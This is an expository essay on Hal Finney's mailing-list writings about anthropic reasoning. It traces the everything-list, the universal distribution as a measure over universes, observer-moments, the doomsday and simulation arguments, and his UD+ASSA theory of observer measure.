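# Hal Finney on anthropic reasoning: doomsday, simulation, copies and the measure of observers

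## Hal Finney, the mailing lists and the ideas under discussion

Anthropic reasoning is the attempt to draw conclusions from one's existence as a certain kind of observer at a certain place and time. The best-known example is the doomsday argument, which uses a person's place in the sequence of human births as evidence that humanity may not last much longer. Philosophers and cosmologists wrote most of the published work on such questions, but people also discussed them on two public e-mail lists, where Hal Finney wrote about them for more than a decade.

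Finney was a programmer. After earning an engineering degree at Caltech, he worked for a video game company, and in 1991 he began volunteering on Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt their messages. He later worked for the PGP company until he retired in 2011. Nathaniel Popper's 2014 obituary in The New York Times describes him as a regular on futurist mailing lists who took up Bitcoin the day its software came out and received the network's first transaction a day later. The Nakamoto Institute's *Hal Finney* page gives his dates as 4 May 1956 to 28 August 2014. He died of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which had left him able to move only his facial muscles.

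### The two mailing lists

The older venue was the Extropians list, the forum of a futurist movement that hoped to use technology to overcome human limits, including lifespan. In January 1998 Finney remarked there that the physical constants seem to fall in a tiny region that permits life, and that some people take this as a reason to believe in God. In reply, Wei Dai, another cryptographic programmer, suggested in *algorithmic complexity of God* (Dai, 1998) that one could look for the shortest program that outputs the parameters of our universe. If that program just stores and prints the numbers, the parameters are essentially random. If it first evolves an intelligent being who then works the numbers out, the simplest explanation is that somebody chose them.

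Finney replied within half an hour (1998). He argued that specifying the exact values of the constants might take a great deal of information, but specifying that they fall in the life-permitting range takes less. He wanted to compare the information content of theories that predict life, and he named two that might be very simple. In one, every variation on our physical parameters exists. In the other, intelligent life evolves in some primordial universe and then creates simulations or baby universes with all sorts of physics.

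Four days later Anders Sandberg (1998), another list member, mentioned in the thread a paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber on computing all possible universes. Dai (1998) replied that its ideas were close to those of the physicist Max Tegmark, though neither cited the other. Dai also doubted that the Extropians list was the right place to continue the discussion. That evening, 15 January 1998, he invited people to join a new list for discussing the idea that all possible universes exist (*ANNOUNCE*, 1998). It became known as the everything-list.

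Dai suggested five questions to start with:

- What is the set of all possible universes?
- What probabilities should I give to the universes I might be in, before and after I look around?
- Why do we take neither the past nor the future to be random, and yet think the future the more random of the two?
- Should we expect many observers, perhaps infinitely many, before we have observed anything at all?
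- How can we, and how should we, predict the future and "postdict" the past?

Dai listed the papers by Schmidhuber and Tegmark as reading, along with a study of the doomsday argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai started threads on the new list until 2010. The two lists continued to overlap. In June 2002, Dai sent both lists a post titled *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, which opened with a quotation from Finney and attacked one of Bostrom's principles.

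### If every universe exists

In *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, Tegmark supposes that the physical world is a mathematical structure. Either all such structures exist physically or only some do, and anyone who answers "some" has to explain the selection. They would have to explain, for example, why there is a world in which the proton has about 1,836 times the mass of the electron but none in which it has 1,996 times. Tegmark proposes that everything that exists mathematically, meaning everything free of contradiction, also exists physically, and that if a structure is complex enough to have self-aware parts, those parts will perceive it as a real world.

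In Schmidhuber's version, set out in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), a possible universe is a computable one. Time goes in discrete steps, and a finite number of bits describes the universe's state at each step. One very short program can run all such universes. It gives every second step of its running time to the first program on an alphabetical list, every second one of the remaining steps to the second program, and so on down the list, so it eventually computes every moment of every universe. Running our universe alone could take far more information than running them all, because the programmer would have to supply as data whatever true randomness its history contains.

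Tegmark's and Schmidhuber's ensembles are probably not the same size. Paddy Leahy, a participant on the everything-list, argued in May 2005 that Tegmark's is bigger because mathematics contains objects that no finite program can describe. Finney (2005) was happy to consider such an ensemble. He wrote that the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, might for all we know be an uncomputable number, but that it was hard to see how our existence could depend on that. Finney's own theory keeps to information patterns and programs, which makes it much closer to Schmidhuber's.

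Either way, if everything exists, then every observation occurs somewhere, so the claim that everything exists predicts nothing by itself. Bostrom (1998) had made a sharper form of this objection to Finney three days before the new list opened. He argued that if all possible worlds exist in equal numbers, then for each orderly world like ours there are countless others in which pink elephants occasionally materialize out of nowhere. We should therefore expect to be in one of those, and we aren't. Finney (1998) first retreated, saying he had meant only universes rather like our own, with different constants and no pink elephants. He then conceded that this restricted view might be just as limited as the single lucky universe he had been trying to avoid.

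Bostrom's argument counts worlds equally, which fails when there are infinitely many worlds or observers. Dai (1999) told Bostrom that nobody can be equally likely to be each of an infinite number of observers. If each observer has the same positive probability, however small, the total is infinite, and if each has probability zero, the total is zero, but the total must be one. So the all-universe hypothesis needs unequal weights. Members of the list called such a weighting a *measure*, a number assigned to a universe, an observer or a moment of experience and used like the probability of finding oneself there. Tegmark's theory also needs a measure, because it predicts that our world is the most "generic" structure consistent with what we observe, and he noted that "generic" has no exact meaning without one.

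Quantum mechanics already had weights that do not come from counting. In the physicist Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, the state of the world always follows the Schrödinger equation and never collapses to a single result. Every possible outcome of a measurement therefore occurs, each in its own branch. The weight of a branch is the square of its amplitude, the number the equation assigns to it.

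Finney (1997) had defended this rule against Bostrom on the Extropians list, using the example of a measurement that should give "spin up" 99% of the time and "spin down" 1%. Because one observer becomes two, Bostrom thought the odds should be even. Finney objected that the split doesn't determine how much weight each of the two has. If the measurement is repeated 20 times, there are about a million branches. Only one has "up" on every line of the record, but it has 82% of the weight. Finney took it as a postulate that weight governs what observers experience, and said one might as well ask why the Schrödinger equation works. His argument refutes the claim that counting is the natural default, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's question about what a "degree of reality" is. The same question arises when the weights belong to whole universes.

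### Weights from the length of programs

Whole universes have no amplitudes to square. The measure that Finney settled on was the *universal distribution*, which comes out of work by the mathematicians Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin. He had suggested it on the Extropians list by August 1998, in an argument about whether a universe with 100 extra rocks in it should start out less probable. (It should, he thought, if one ignores where the rocks are, because it has the greater entropy.)

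The construction begins with a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer able to run any program. Each time the machine needs another bit of input, toss a fair coin and write down 0 or 1. If the machine eventually halts with some pattern as its output, the bits it has read by then are the program. Any particular program of $n$ bits comes up with probability $(1/2)^n$. Several programs may output the same pattern $x$, so the weight of $x$ is the sum over all of them:

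$$P(x) = \sum_{p\ \text{outputs}\ x} 2^{-|p|} \approx 2^{-K(x)}$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $K(x)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The approximation holds up to a constant factor, because the shortest programs dominate the sum. (Schmidhuber's machine also reads commas, so each symbol there costs a factor of three.)

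Small differences in program length change a universe's weight a lot. If the shortest program for one universe has 1,000 bits and the shortest program for another has 1,020, the first universe gets $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, times the weight of the second.

The same arithmetic solves most of the problem of the pink elephants. Suppose that specifying one irregularity in a lawful universe takes 20 extra bits. There are about a million different 20-bit irregularities, so under equal counting the disorderly worlds outnumber the lawful one by a million to one. Under the universal distribution, each disorderly world has about a millionth of the lawful world's weight, so all of them together weigh only about as much as it does. Longer irregularities are more numerous, but each has less weight, and the total stays bounded because the probabilities of all halting programs cannot add up to more than one.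 Russell Standish, a mathematician on the everything-list, argued in *White Rabbits, Measure and Max* that we should therefore expect simple laws and a long evolution leading up to conscious beings. Schmidhuber inferred that if a short program is running our universe, some of its regularity ought to continue.

The weights depend on which universal machine is used to calculate them. Any universal machine can imitate any other, given a suitable translation program as a prefix, so two machines' weights for the same pattern differ by no more than a constant factor. But that factor can be large, since a translation program of only a few dozen bits could wipe out the millionfold advantage in the example above. Finney (2005) worried about this in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, writing that one machine might make heads likelier and another tails, and that they can't both be right. He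 hoped that a particular machine would some day stand out as the obvious one, but admitted that this might sound unlikely.

Leahy suspected more generally that one can get any answer by picking the right measure. He thought that people in a universe with obviously complicated laws would be writing papers about how natural it is to favour complexity. Finney granted that the argument for the universal distribution was far from iron-clad, but pointed out that the distribution began decades earlier as pure mathematics, not as a way to explain our universe. That is a fair reply to the charge of fitting the measure to the data, though the mathematicians also lived in this universe, which may have influenced what seemed natural to them.

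Finney's second point is stronger because it makes the theory refutable. Our physics looks much more complicated than it needs to be, since very simple rule systems can support computation. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off. If the all-universe hypothesis is right, either our laws will turn out to be much simpler than they appear, or those very simple universes cannot hold stable living things.

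### Observers and observer-moments

A measure over universes is not enough to determine what an observer should expect to see, since one universe may contain billions of observers and another none. Bostrom's *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) is that observers should reason as if they were randomly sampled from all observers in some reference class, meaning those who count as relevantly like them. Finney often called this "self selection".

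Sampling by "observer", however, makes an assumption about identity, because it treats a whole life as one item in the draw. In a post to the everything-list on 18 May 1999, an unnamed sender objected to this and proposed a "strong" version that samples "observer-instants", a term Dai (1998) had used in *possibilities for I and Q*. The usual term later became *observer-moment*. Finney defines it in the undated *Summary of UDASSA* as one moment of an observer's conscious existence, short enough that nothing perceptible changes within it.

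Counting observer-moments instead of observers can change the odds. *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter by Bostrom, describes two observers in separate dark rooms. One exists for two hours in Room 1 and the other for one hour in Room 2, and neither can remember how long they have been there. If we count observers, each should assign a probability of 1/2 to being in Room 1, because there is one observer in each room. If we count observer-moments, the probability is 2/3, because Room 1 has twice as many as Room 2. Bostrom supports the second answer with a betting argument. If both observers have to bet every five minutes on which room they are in, 24 of the 36 bets take place in Room 1, so the fair odds are two to one. The length of a moment doesn't matter as long as all moments are equally long.

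Under the *absolute self-selection assumption* (ASSA), you should still treat your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, but each one's chance of being drawn is proportional to its measure. Suppose every moment in Room 2 had four times the measure of a moment in Room 1. Room 1 would then have a total weight of two and Room 2 a total weight of four, so the probability of being in Room 1 would drop from 2/3 to 1/3.

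Not everyone on the list accepted the ASSA or meant the same thing by it. Its rival was the relative version (RSSA), which starts from your current moment and gives probabilities for the next one. Jacques Mallah called the absolute camp correct and the relative one "idiotic". Standish (2000) replied with his own definition, which confined the ASSA to the moments of a single individual's life. Five years later Jesse Mazer argued that a final theory could use both, with absolute probabilities for the moments and conditional ones for the steps between them. Standish (2005) agreed that both kinds of measure can coexist but held that the two principles are incompatible, because under each one you regard yourself as a sample from a different distribution.

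Finney took the absolute side. In July 2005, building on a proposal of Dai's, he combined the universal distribution with the ASSA under the name UD + ASSA. He was much surer of the distribution, which he considered the most important part, than of the ASSA, and he did not think the choice between the ASSA and its alternatives was fundamental.

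## The doomsday argument and the simulation argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter was the first to think of the doomsday argument, but he did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie first set it out clearly in print, in 1989, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott published his own version in 1993. Bostrom gives this history in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, where he states the argument as strongly as he can, although he thinks it fails.

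Leslie's version has four premises:

1. We don't know how many humans will ever live, but what we know about wars, asteroids and other dangers gives each possible total some prior probability.
2. About 60 billion humans have been born so far, so your birth rank is roughly 60 billion.
3. You should reason as if you were a random sample from all humans, past, present and future. (This is the self-sampling assumption with all humans as the reference class.)
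4. You should update by Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability it gives to your evidence.

Suppose that only two totals are possible, 100 billion and 100 trillion, and that you start out thinking them equally likely. By premise 3, if there are $N$ humans in all, your chance of having any particular rank is $1/N$. So

$$P(\text{100 billion} \mid \text{your rank}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 10^{-11}}{\tfrac12 \cdot 10^{-11} + \tfrac12 \cdot 10^{-14}} = \frac{1000}{1001} \approx 99.9\%$$

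Moderate optimism at the start doesn't help much. In Bostrom's example, the probability of the smaller total rises from 5% to about 98%. But Leslie stressed that the argument only shifts probabilities. Someone who initially favoured the larger total at a million to one would still favour it at a thousand to one.

Gott's version of the doomsday argument doesn't use priors. If you come upon something at a random point in its existence, you can be 95% confident that its future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Applying this to human births gives a range of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion people still to be born. Bostrom objects that we usually know more than a thing's age. For example, a terrorist who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight with a truckload of explosives shouldn't estimate its future from how long it has stood.

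In *The Doomsday argument*, Bostrom (1997) explained Leslie's version to the Extropians with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. If you draw ball number 7 from one of them, that urn is almost certainly the one with ten. Nobody disputes that calculation, but people disagree about whether having a birth rank is comparable to drawing a ball.

### Finney changes his mind, 1996

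Finney came across the doomsday argument in a passing remark in an essay by the economist Robin Hanson. In *Midpoint of history?*, Finney (1996) apologized for discussing it without having read the original. He at first took it to imply that about as many people will live after us as before us.

Finney objected to the doomsday argument on the grounds that nobody had selected him at random. He would live out his life in 1996 whether or not the human race destroyed itself a few years later, so being alive then was not evidence for either outcome. He also asked who was supposed to be in the sampling pool. If humans soon turned into posthumans, would the argument have correctly predicted the end of the human race, and how big would the change have to be? He could see no way to answer such questions, and he thought the argument was invalid if they had no answers.

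A week later Bostrom passed on Leslie's answer that you can choose whatever reference class you like. You consider your position within *Homo sapiens* if that is what interests you, or within all intelligent life descended from humans if you are interested in that. Bostrom also corrected Finney's summary, noting that the argument does not imply that we should expect to be at the midpoint.

By 5 December Finney had a copy of Leslie's book, *The End of the World*, and was looking for a future consistent with the argument. He suggested that almost everyone in the future might be a "mental descendant" of somebody alive now or soon. If most population growth comes from uploaded minds copying themselves, nearly everyone who ever lives will remember the years around 2000, so we shouldn't be surprised to be living through them. Finney was not sure that this worked. A defender of the argument could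 say that we should still be surprised to find ourselves this early in our lives rather than later, when there are more of us. He thought this reply assumed a doubtful model of time. But the reply is very strong if you sample observer-moments instead of whole lives, as Finney did by 2005, because the moments around 2000 would be a tiny fraction of the total.

That same evening he defended the random-selection premise against another list member, who had made much the same objection as he had three weeks before. If you know that one blood type predominates in a country, but not which, then learning your own type is evidence about the common one. Finney then imagined two possible histories. In one, more than 99.99999% of humans are born in era 1 and the rest in era 2. In the other, the split is 60% to 40%. If you find that you were born in era 2, shouldn't you strongly reject the first history?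 (The evidence favours the second by at least four million to one.)

The blood-type example is weaker support than it looks, because the population is the same size whichever type is common, whereas the doomsday hypotheses differ in how many people there are. In 1998, the main point of disagreement became whether that difference matters.

### The exchange of August 1998

On 14 August 1998 Finney wrote that he had often convinced himself he had a refutation of the doomsday argument, only to decide that it was "more difficult than it seems". He said that most members of most species who apply the argument to themselves will be right, because most of them are somewhere around the middle.

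Finney offered a possible way out of the doomsday argument, based on the fact that we live in the era when people first discovered it. Every species that discovers the argument must pass through such an era, however long the species lasts, so we can't infer from living in it how much time remains. It is easy to imagine that most species don't discover fire halfway through their history, and the same goes for the doomsday argument.

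Bostrom replied that Finney was in effect taking everyone who knows about the argument as the reference class. The conclusion would then be that few people will know about it in the future, either because there will be few people or because they will have forgotten it. This doesn't quite address Finney's point, because his class was narrower. It included only the people who live when the argument is new, and they would observe the same thing whether the future is short or long. But Finney gave no reason to prefer that class, and almost anyone in history could point to some recent milestone and claim exemption on the same grounds.

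Finney also disliked any formulation in which he might have been born at another time. Bostrom asked whether Finney knew the exact second of his birth. Since people can be unsure of the minute, and some old people are unsure of the year, Bostrom asked where the limit to such uncertainty was.

Hanson joined in that day, after spending 24 hours reviewing the literature. He pointed out that the argument predicts change, not necessarily doom, since our descendants may just stop being "like us". He also thought the effect was often small. In one published calculation that treated every total population as equally likely beforehand, learning that you have a low birth rank changes the expected total by less than a factor of ten.

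Two weeks later Hanson (1998), in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, used a toy model to show how much the probability of early doom depends on the reference class. The model has four equally likely universes. The first never has any humans. The second has one human, followed by early extinction. The third has three humans, and the fourth has the same three followed by four posthumans. You know only that you are a human living at time 3, and each of the last three universes has exactly one such human. An ordinary analysis therefore gives a 1/3 chance of early doom, meaning that you are in the second universe. If you are a random draw from humans and posthumans, the chance rises to 68%. (Hanson gives 72%, but his own expression, $1/(1 + 1/3 + 1/7)$, comes to 68%.) It is 60% if the class includes only humans, and 32% if it also includes monkeys, slightly below the ordinary answer.

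Leslie's advice to choose any reference class you like must be incomplete, because the question each time is whether the second universe is the real one, and that can't have three different right answers. Finney was right to worry about the sampling pool in 1996.

Hanson's main objection was that the doomsday argument assumes you were bound to exist somewhere in human history, however many people there would be. You might instead be more likely to exist in a universe with more people. He compared this to a touring musician who wakes up in a hotel room with amnesia. Only a quarter of musicians have lasting careers, but those who do spend three times as many days in hotels, so the musician should put the probability of a lasting career at one half. If he then learns that his first hit has only just come out, the probability falls back to one in four. In the calculation above, existing at all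 favours 100 trillion people by a thousand to one, and having an early birth rank favours 100 billion by the same ratio. The two cancel, leaving your original odds unchanged.

Philosophers now call Hanson's premise the self-indication assumption, and it has its own problem. If two theories of the universe fit the data equally well but one implies a trillion times as many observers, the assumption makes that theory a trillion times more likely before anyone has run an experiment to decide between them. Hanson saw a related difficulty in his preferred setup, which lets "I" be any piece of matter, including a rock. If you give any chance at all to a universe with infinitely many humans, it seems you must be certain that you live in an infinite one.

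On 24 August Finney proposed taking the priors from the universal distribution. His penalty for universes with extra rocks or more varied contents would strengthen the doomsday conclusion. But if the prior depends on program length, size reduces it very little. A program for a world where humanity reaches 100 trillion need not be longer than one for a world where it stops at 100 billion, and it may well be shorter if stopping takes an extra instruction. Either way, the proposal fills in premise 1 but does not change premise 3, the disputed one.

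### Many civilizations

So far the argument has concerned our civilization alone. In April 2003 Finney took up an inequality from Mitchell Porter, another list member, about civilizations in general. If the doomsday argument is valid on a cosmic scale, Porter wrote, then

$$\text{frequency of doomsday civilizations} \;\geq\; N \times \text{frequency of diaspora civilizations}$$

where $N$ is the typical population of a civilization that spreads through space divided by that of one that dies early. The inequality is what it takes for at least half of all observers to live in the doomed civilizations. If a spacefaring civilization has a billion times as many members, there must be at least a billion doomed ones for every one that expands.

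Finney found this interesting and noted that a paper the list had discussed a few months earlier, *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* by Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, made a similar point in words. The paper's calculation goes further than the passage he quoted. In an infinite universe with every kind of civilization, you are more likely to belong to a long-lived one because it has more members. Learning that you were born early exactly cancels that advantage, so the chance that our civilization is short-lived equals the fraction of civilizations that are short-lived.

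The argument still applies to the fraction of civilizations that die young, since our being early is less surprising if most of them do. Knobe and colleagues call this "universal doomsday". It gives us extra reason to fear that solar systems like ours generally contain a lot of asteroids, but not that one particular asteroid is heading for the Earth.

The result is usually much milder. In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) started by treating every possible fraction of long-lived civilizations as equally likely. If a long-lived civilization has a million times as many members as a short-lived one, our chance of long-term survival falls from one half to about 7%. The traditional argument would cut it from one half to about one in a million. But the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If we begin by considering it fairly plausible that there are many separate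 threats, the chance of survival can again fall to a few in a million.

### What UD+ASSA predicts about our numbers

By July 2005 Finney had turned this kind of reasoning into a test of his own theory, UD+ASSA. He listed among its predictions that there should not be vastly more aliens in the universe than humans, vastly more observers in the universe's entire future than people alive today, or vastly more conscious animals than people.

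The theory reaches this conclusion through measure. Finney held that you should expect to be an observer of relatively high measure and that copies add to measure, so a more numerous kind of observer has more measure in total. If the future contains a billion times as many people as the present, those future people have nearly all human measure, and a person picked at random in proportion to measure would almost certainly be one of them. The same reasoning applies to aliens and animals.

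One complication is that Finney weighed observers by the resources they use rather than by their number. Under the rule he took from Dai, a universe contributes to an observer-moment's measure in proportion to the share of the universe's resources that the moment uses. A thousand future minds that each run on a thousandth of a human brain's resources would together weigh only as much as one human mind. The theory therefore counts against a future that devotes vastly more resources to conscious experience, which need not be a future with vastly more people.

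A more serious difficulty is that every universe exists in this theory, and your present moment occurs in many of them. Take two universes of equal measure and size whose histories are identical up to today. In one, humanity dies out after 100 billion births, and in the other it goes on to 100 trillion. Your present moment uses the same share of resources in both, so both contribute equally to its measure. Given that you are having this moment, the two futures are still equally likely. There is no doomsday shift, for the same reason that Knobe and colleagues found none for a single civilization.

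So UD+ASSA supports the prediction about our future less directly than Finney's list suggests, and only in a weaker form. If populous futures held most of the measure across all universes, it would be very surprising to find ourselves here, so if UD+ASSA is right, they probably don't hold most of it. Our own future is then probably not populous either, but only because civilizations in general rarely expand. Discovering that civilizations usually expand would count against the theory, which is what Finney wanted from a prediction.

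The prediction about animals is the only one of the three that we can begin to check today. A simple count seems to go against it, because birds and fish far outnumber people. It can be right only if most of them are not conscious, their moments carry little measure, or they don't belong in the comparison. Finney restricted the comparison to things of "similar nature and complexity to our own", which might well exclude them, but then the answer again depends on the sampling pool.

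### The simulation argument

The 1996 post gave one more answer to the doomsday argument, which accepted random selection but tried to show that we are typical. If humanity lives forever, as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler had imagined, and spends much of its time simulating the past, then the average person comes from the era our descendants simulate most. Finney guessed that this would be the brief transition from cavemen to "posthuman gods", especially the age when people first realized what was happening, and that Extropians discussing such ideas might be simulated most of all.

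Bostrom found this implausible. He thought it naive to suppose that posthumans would want to watch us trim our fingernails over and over. Even if they did, many of them would presumably share each simulation, so the viewers would still outnumber the simulated people and we would still be atypical.

Five years later Bostrom put forward a simulation argument himself, first in a draft, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001), and then in the published paper, *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. He estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take at most about $10^{36}$ operations, while a computer with the mass of a planet could perform $10^{42}$ every second. Let $f_P$ be the fraction of civilizations at our level that reach a posthuman stage, $f_I$ the fraction of those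 that are interested in running simulations of their ancestors, and $N_I$ the average number that the interested ones run. The fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then

$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P\, f_I\, N_I}{f_P\, f_I\, N_I + 1}$$

If one civilization in a hundred becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested one runs a million, then $f_{sim}$ is 100/101, or about 99%. Since $N_I$ could be far larger than a million, at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilizations become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilizations run such simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation.

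Finney's argument covers only the last of these three possibilities. He started from a future in which our descendants survive and simulate us, and used it to explain why we find ourselves in this era. Bostrom doesn't assume any such future. His argument also implies that anyone who is confident of not living in a simulation has to accept one of the other two possibilities. Finney's post contains no similar argument.

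The two arguments also count different people. Finney was answering the doomsday argument, so he needed simulated people to outnumber everyone else, including posthumans, and Bostrom attacked this weakness. Bostrom's formula leaves posthumans out, since they know that they aren't living in the early 21st century. It therefore needs only a weaker rule, which applies when you have no information about which group you belong to. For example, if $x$% of people carry some undetectable stretch of junk DNA, you should be $x$% confident that you carry it. But Bostrom's argument doesn't explain why we live *now*, because an ancestor simulation in his sense covers the whole of human history. Finney's tries to explain this, but has to guess what posthumans find interesting.

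Bostrom knew Finney's version, since he had answered it in 1996. He thanks Finney and Porter, among others, for comments in both the draft and the published paper, but he doesn't say what the comments were or credit Finney with the argument in either. By December 2001 he had become more open-minded about why anyone would run such simulations. When a list member asked about this, Bostrom answered that reasons were not hard to think of, and named curiosity, art and nostalgia among them.

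When Bostrom explained his conclusion to the list that month, he assumed that readers did not believe they were in a simulation. Finney asked what evidence there was either way. Hanson had suggested that simulations would tend to be interesting, so living in interesting times might be slight evidence for being in one, but we know very little about what our descendants would want. Finney wrote that the question was "very much open". This was much more cautious than his guess about Extropians in 1996.

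By May 2005 Finney thought that the question of whether you live in a simulation, as people usually put it, has no single answer. An observer contains much less information than a world, so many different worlds are consistent with everything you have observed, and he held that you occupy all of them. If some of those worlds are simulations and others are not, you are in both kinds. You can still ask how much of your present moment's measure comes from simulations.

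That can give a very different answer from Bostrom's head count. Suppose that our descendants run a billion simulations of your present moment, each using a billionth of the resources your original brain used. By Bostrom's count, you are almost certainly in a simulation. By the resource rule that Finney described in July, the simulations have the same total weight as the original, so the odds within that universe are even. You would also have to add the simulations in every other universe that contains your moment, including universes with physics unlike ours. Nobody knows how to calculate that total.

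The possibility of simulations also complicates Finney's prediction that the future will not contain vastly more observers than are alive today. A billion simulations of our era would add a vast number of observers, but their experiences would be just like ours, so it would be no surprise that we have such experiences. A future with vastly more observers is evidence against UD+ASSA only if most of them can tell that they are not us.

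## The UD+ASSA theory of how much each observer-moment counts

Dai made his proposal six years before Finney gave UD+ASSA its name. It came out of a thread that Dai began on the everything-list on 14 January 1999 with *consciousness based on information or computation?* (Dai 1999). If two computers independently run the same conscious program on the same inputs, they should contribute twice as much to the measure of that experience as one would. Dai asked whether this is still true if the second computer only copies the first one's state after every operation.

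Nobody could answer without saying when a physical system counts as running a given program. Dai therefore leaned towards basing consciousness on information instead. Mallah (1999), in *The implementation problem*, replied that this didn't help, since nobody had defined either when a physical system contains the right information.

Finney (1999), in *Computability of consciousness*, explained the puzzle to the Extropians as a conflict between three plausible statements: whether a system is running a certain program is a matter of interpretation, running the right program creates a conscious being, and whether a conscious being exists is an objective fact. If the first two are true, your sofa contains the mind of Albert Einstein under some interpretation of its molecules. Finney preferred to give up the first statement. A fairly simple mapping connects Einstein's brain to his thoughts, whereas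 a mapping from the sofa would have to be hugely elaborate. That June, Finney recalled that he had proposed a similar test many years before and that other people had rejected it.

Dai applied such a test across all possible universes, where it gives a weight rather than a verdict. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates the proposal to 21 January 1999. Nine days later Finney restated it as counting the information needed both to create a mind and to locate it in a program's output. But it seemed odd to him to give a mind less weight for being buried in noise, since a string of bits doesn't "know" what surrounds it. He also thought one could just as plausibly penalize a program for its running time or the size of its output.

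### The formula

In 2005 Finney set out the method in detail. The first step is to represent the observer-moment as a definite pattern. His example was a man eating chocolate ice cream and listening to Beethoven's Fifth on his 30th birthday. You would scan the man's brain, remove everything that makes no difference to the experience, and write down the rest as a string of bits, $x$.

Next you need a program $p$, of $n$ bits, that generates a universe. Its raw output would probably describe events at the Planck scale, which is vastly smaller than a neuron, so you couldn't read $x$ directly from it. Dai's *interpretation program* $q$, of $m$ bits, extracts $x$ from that output. It contains the brain's position in space and time, its size and layout, and rules for recognizing when a neuron fires.

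The two programs have probabilities $2^{-n}$ and $2^{-m}$, so this universe contributes $2^{-(n+m)}$ to the measure of the moment. Adding up all the universes and all the ways of finding the moment in them gives

$$\mu(x) = \sum_{(p,q)\,:\;q(p)\,=\,x} 2^{-(|p|+|q|)}$$

where $q(p)$ is what the interpretation program outputs when it reads the universe that $p$ generates. Besides ordinary worlds and simulations, the sum includes even a universe that contains nothing but one brain for one moment.

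Together, $p$ and $q$ form one program that outputs $x$, so you could apply the universal distribution to $x$ directly. Finney preferred the two steps because they show how much of your measure comes from the world you seem to live in and how much from worlds where you are a brain in a vat. But this assumes that two-part programs supply most of the measure of moments like ours, which Finney "strongly suspected" but could not prove.

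His estimates explain why he suspected it. It takes about 300 bits to pick out a brain-sized piece of space in the visible universe. (The visible universe has a volume of about $4 \times 10^{80}$ cubic metres and a brain takes up about a litre, which gives roughly $2^{278}$ possible places. Picking out a tenth of a second since the Big Bang takes another 62 bits.) Finney put the whole interpretation program at under 1,000 bits. Writing out the moment itself would take at least gigabytes, and one gigabyte is 8 billion bits. Even if the laws of physics take up 10 million bits, describing the moment through the universe is nearly 8 billion bits shorter than writing it out directly, and each bit saved doubles the weight.

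But a thousand bits looks far too few. The address takes 300, which leaves less than 90 characters of text for rules that can identify a thought in raw physics. In 2008 Finney remembered his estimate as tens of thousands of bits, apparently for the universe and the brain scan together. The argument holds with either figure, because the alternative still takes billions of bits.

Soon after Dai's proposal, Finney (1999) had made a first attempt at these calculations in *Information content of the brain*, which considered simulating a brain for 70 years without a universe around it. The program would have to store everything the person sees, hears and touches, which is about $10^{18}$ bits. It would also have to store the brain's own state, which might take $10^{13}$ bits if the synapses of the cortex are enough, or $2 \times 10^{27}$ if every molecule matters. With the larger figure, simulating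 the brain alone takes no more bits than generating a real universe, because describing the brain dominates both totals. With the smaller figure, which Finney thought more realistic, the real universe takes fewer bits because its laws generate the sensory input, so the program doesn't have to store it.

### Counting programs, crystals and zombies

A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever is one of the shortest possible, and it eventually prints the pattern of every possible observer-moment. If each moment received the program's whole weight, we should conclude that we are probably numbers in a list, and the all-universe hypothesis would predict nothing. Under Dai's formula, the counting program contributes almost nothing, because the interpretation program needs about as many bits to locate a number in the list as the number itself contains. It therefore has to include a full description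 of the moment.

The same reasoning rules out minds "found" in crystals or vats of water. In the time it takes one neuron to fire, billions of molecules collide in a neuron-sized region of water. You can pick out a pattern that matches your own thoughts by ignoring nearly all of those collisions. But you would need a full description of the thoughts to know which collisions to ignore, so the water adds nothing to that description.

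The question of whether a system is conscious then becomes how much it contributes to the measure of an experience. In 2008 Finney applied this to a thought experiment the list was discussing, in which Alice's brain fails but her neurons keep firing correctly because cosmic rays happen to hit them. One dead neuron would make no difference, since a scanning program would need some error correction anyway. But if thousands of synapses stopped working, a program that accepted a lucky cosmic ray in place of a signal from the next neuron might need hundreds of extra bits, which would cut Alice's contribution by a factor of at least $2^{100}$. In that case, Finney said, she would have to count as a zombie, someone who behaves normally but experiences nothing. He added that the answer depends on what the shortest scanning program looks at, which we could learn only from a developed science of the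 brain.

### Why a small, fast mind would count for less

Under this theory, a moment counts in proportion to the resources it uses because larger things can be located with shorter addresses. Halving a mind's volume adds one bit to the address, which halves the mind's measure. A computer with a millionth of a brain's volume needs about 20 more bits, so its moments have about a millionth of the measure. Slow moments also have more measure than fast ones, because the address doesn't need to specify their time as precisely.

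Many transhumanists hoped to upload themselves to tiny, extremely fast computers. Finney pointed out that by this formula, doing so would be like taking a large chance of dying, and he was tentatively inclined to accept this. However, only the smaller size would reduce a mind's total measure over a year. A mind that runs a thousand times faster has moments with a thousandth of the measure, but it has a thousand times as many of them per second, so its total is unchanged.

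In January 1999, Finney imagined spending half his days with a big brain and half with a small one, and asked whether he should be puzzled on the small-brain days. Dai replied that you can't directly experience your measure, just as you couldn't tell if somebody gradually replaced your neurons with chips that simulate them. An uploaded person would therefore feel normal despite the loss of measure, and the loss is a danger only if measure determines which future you should expect.

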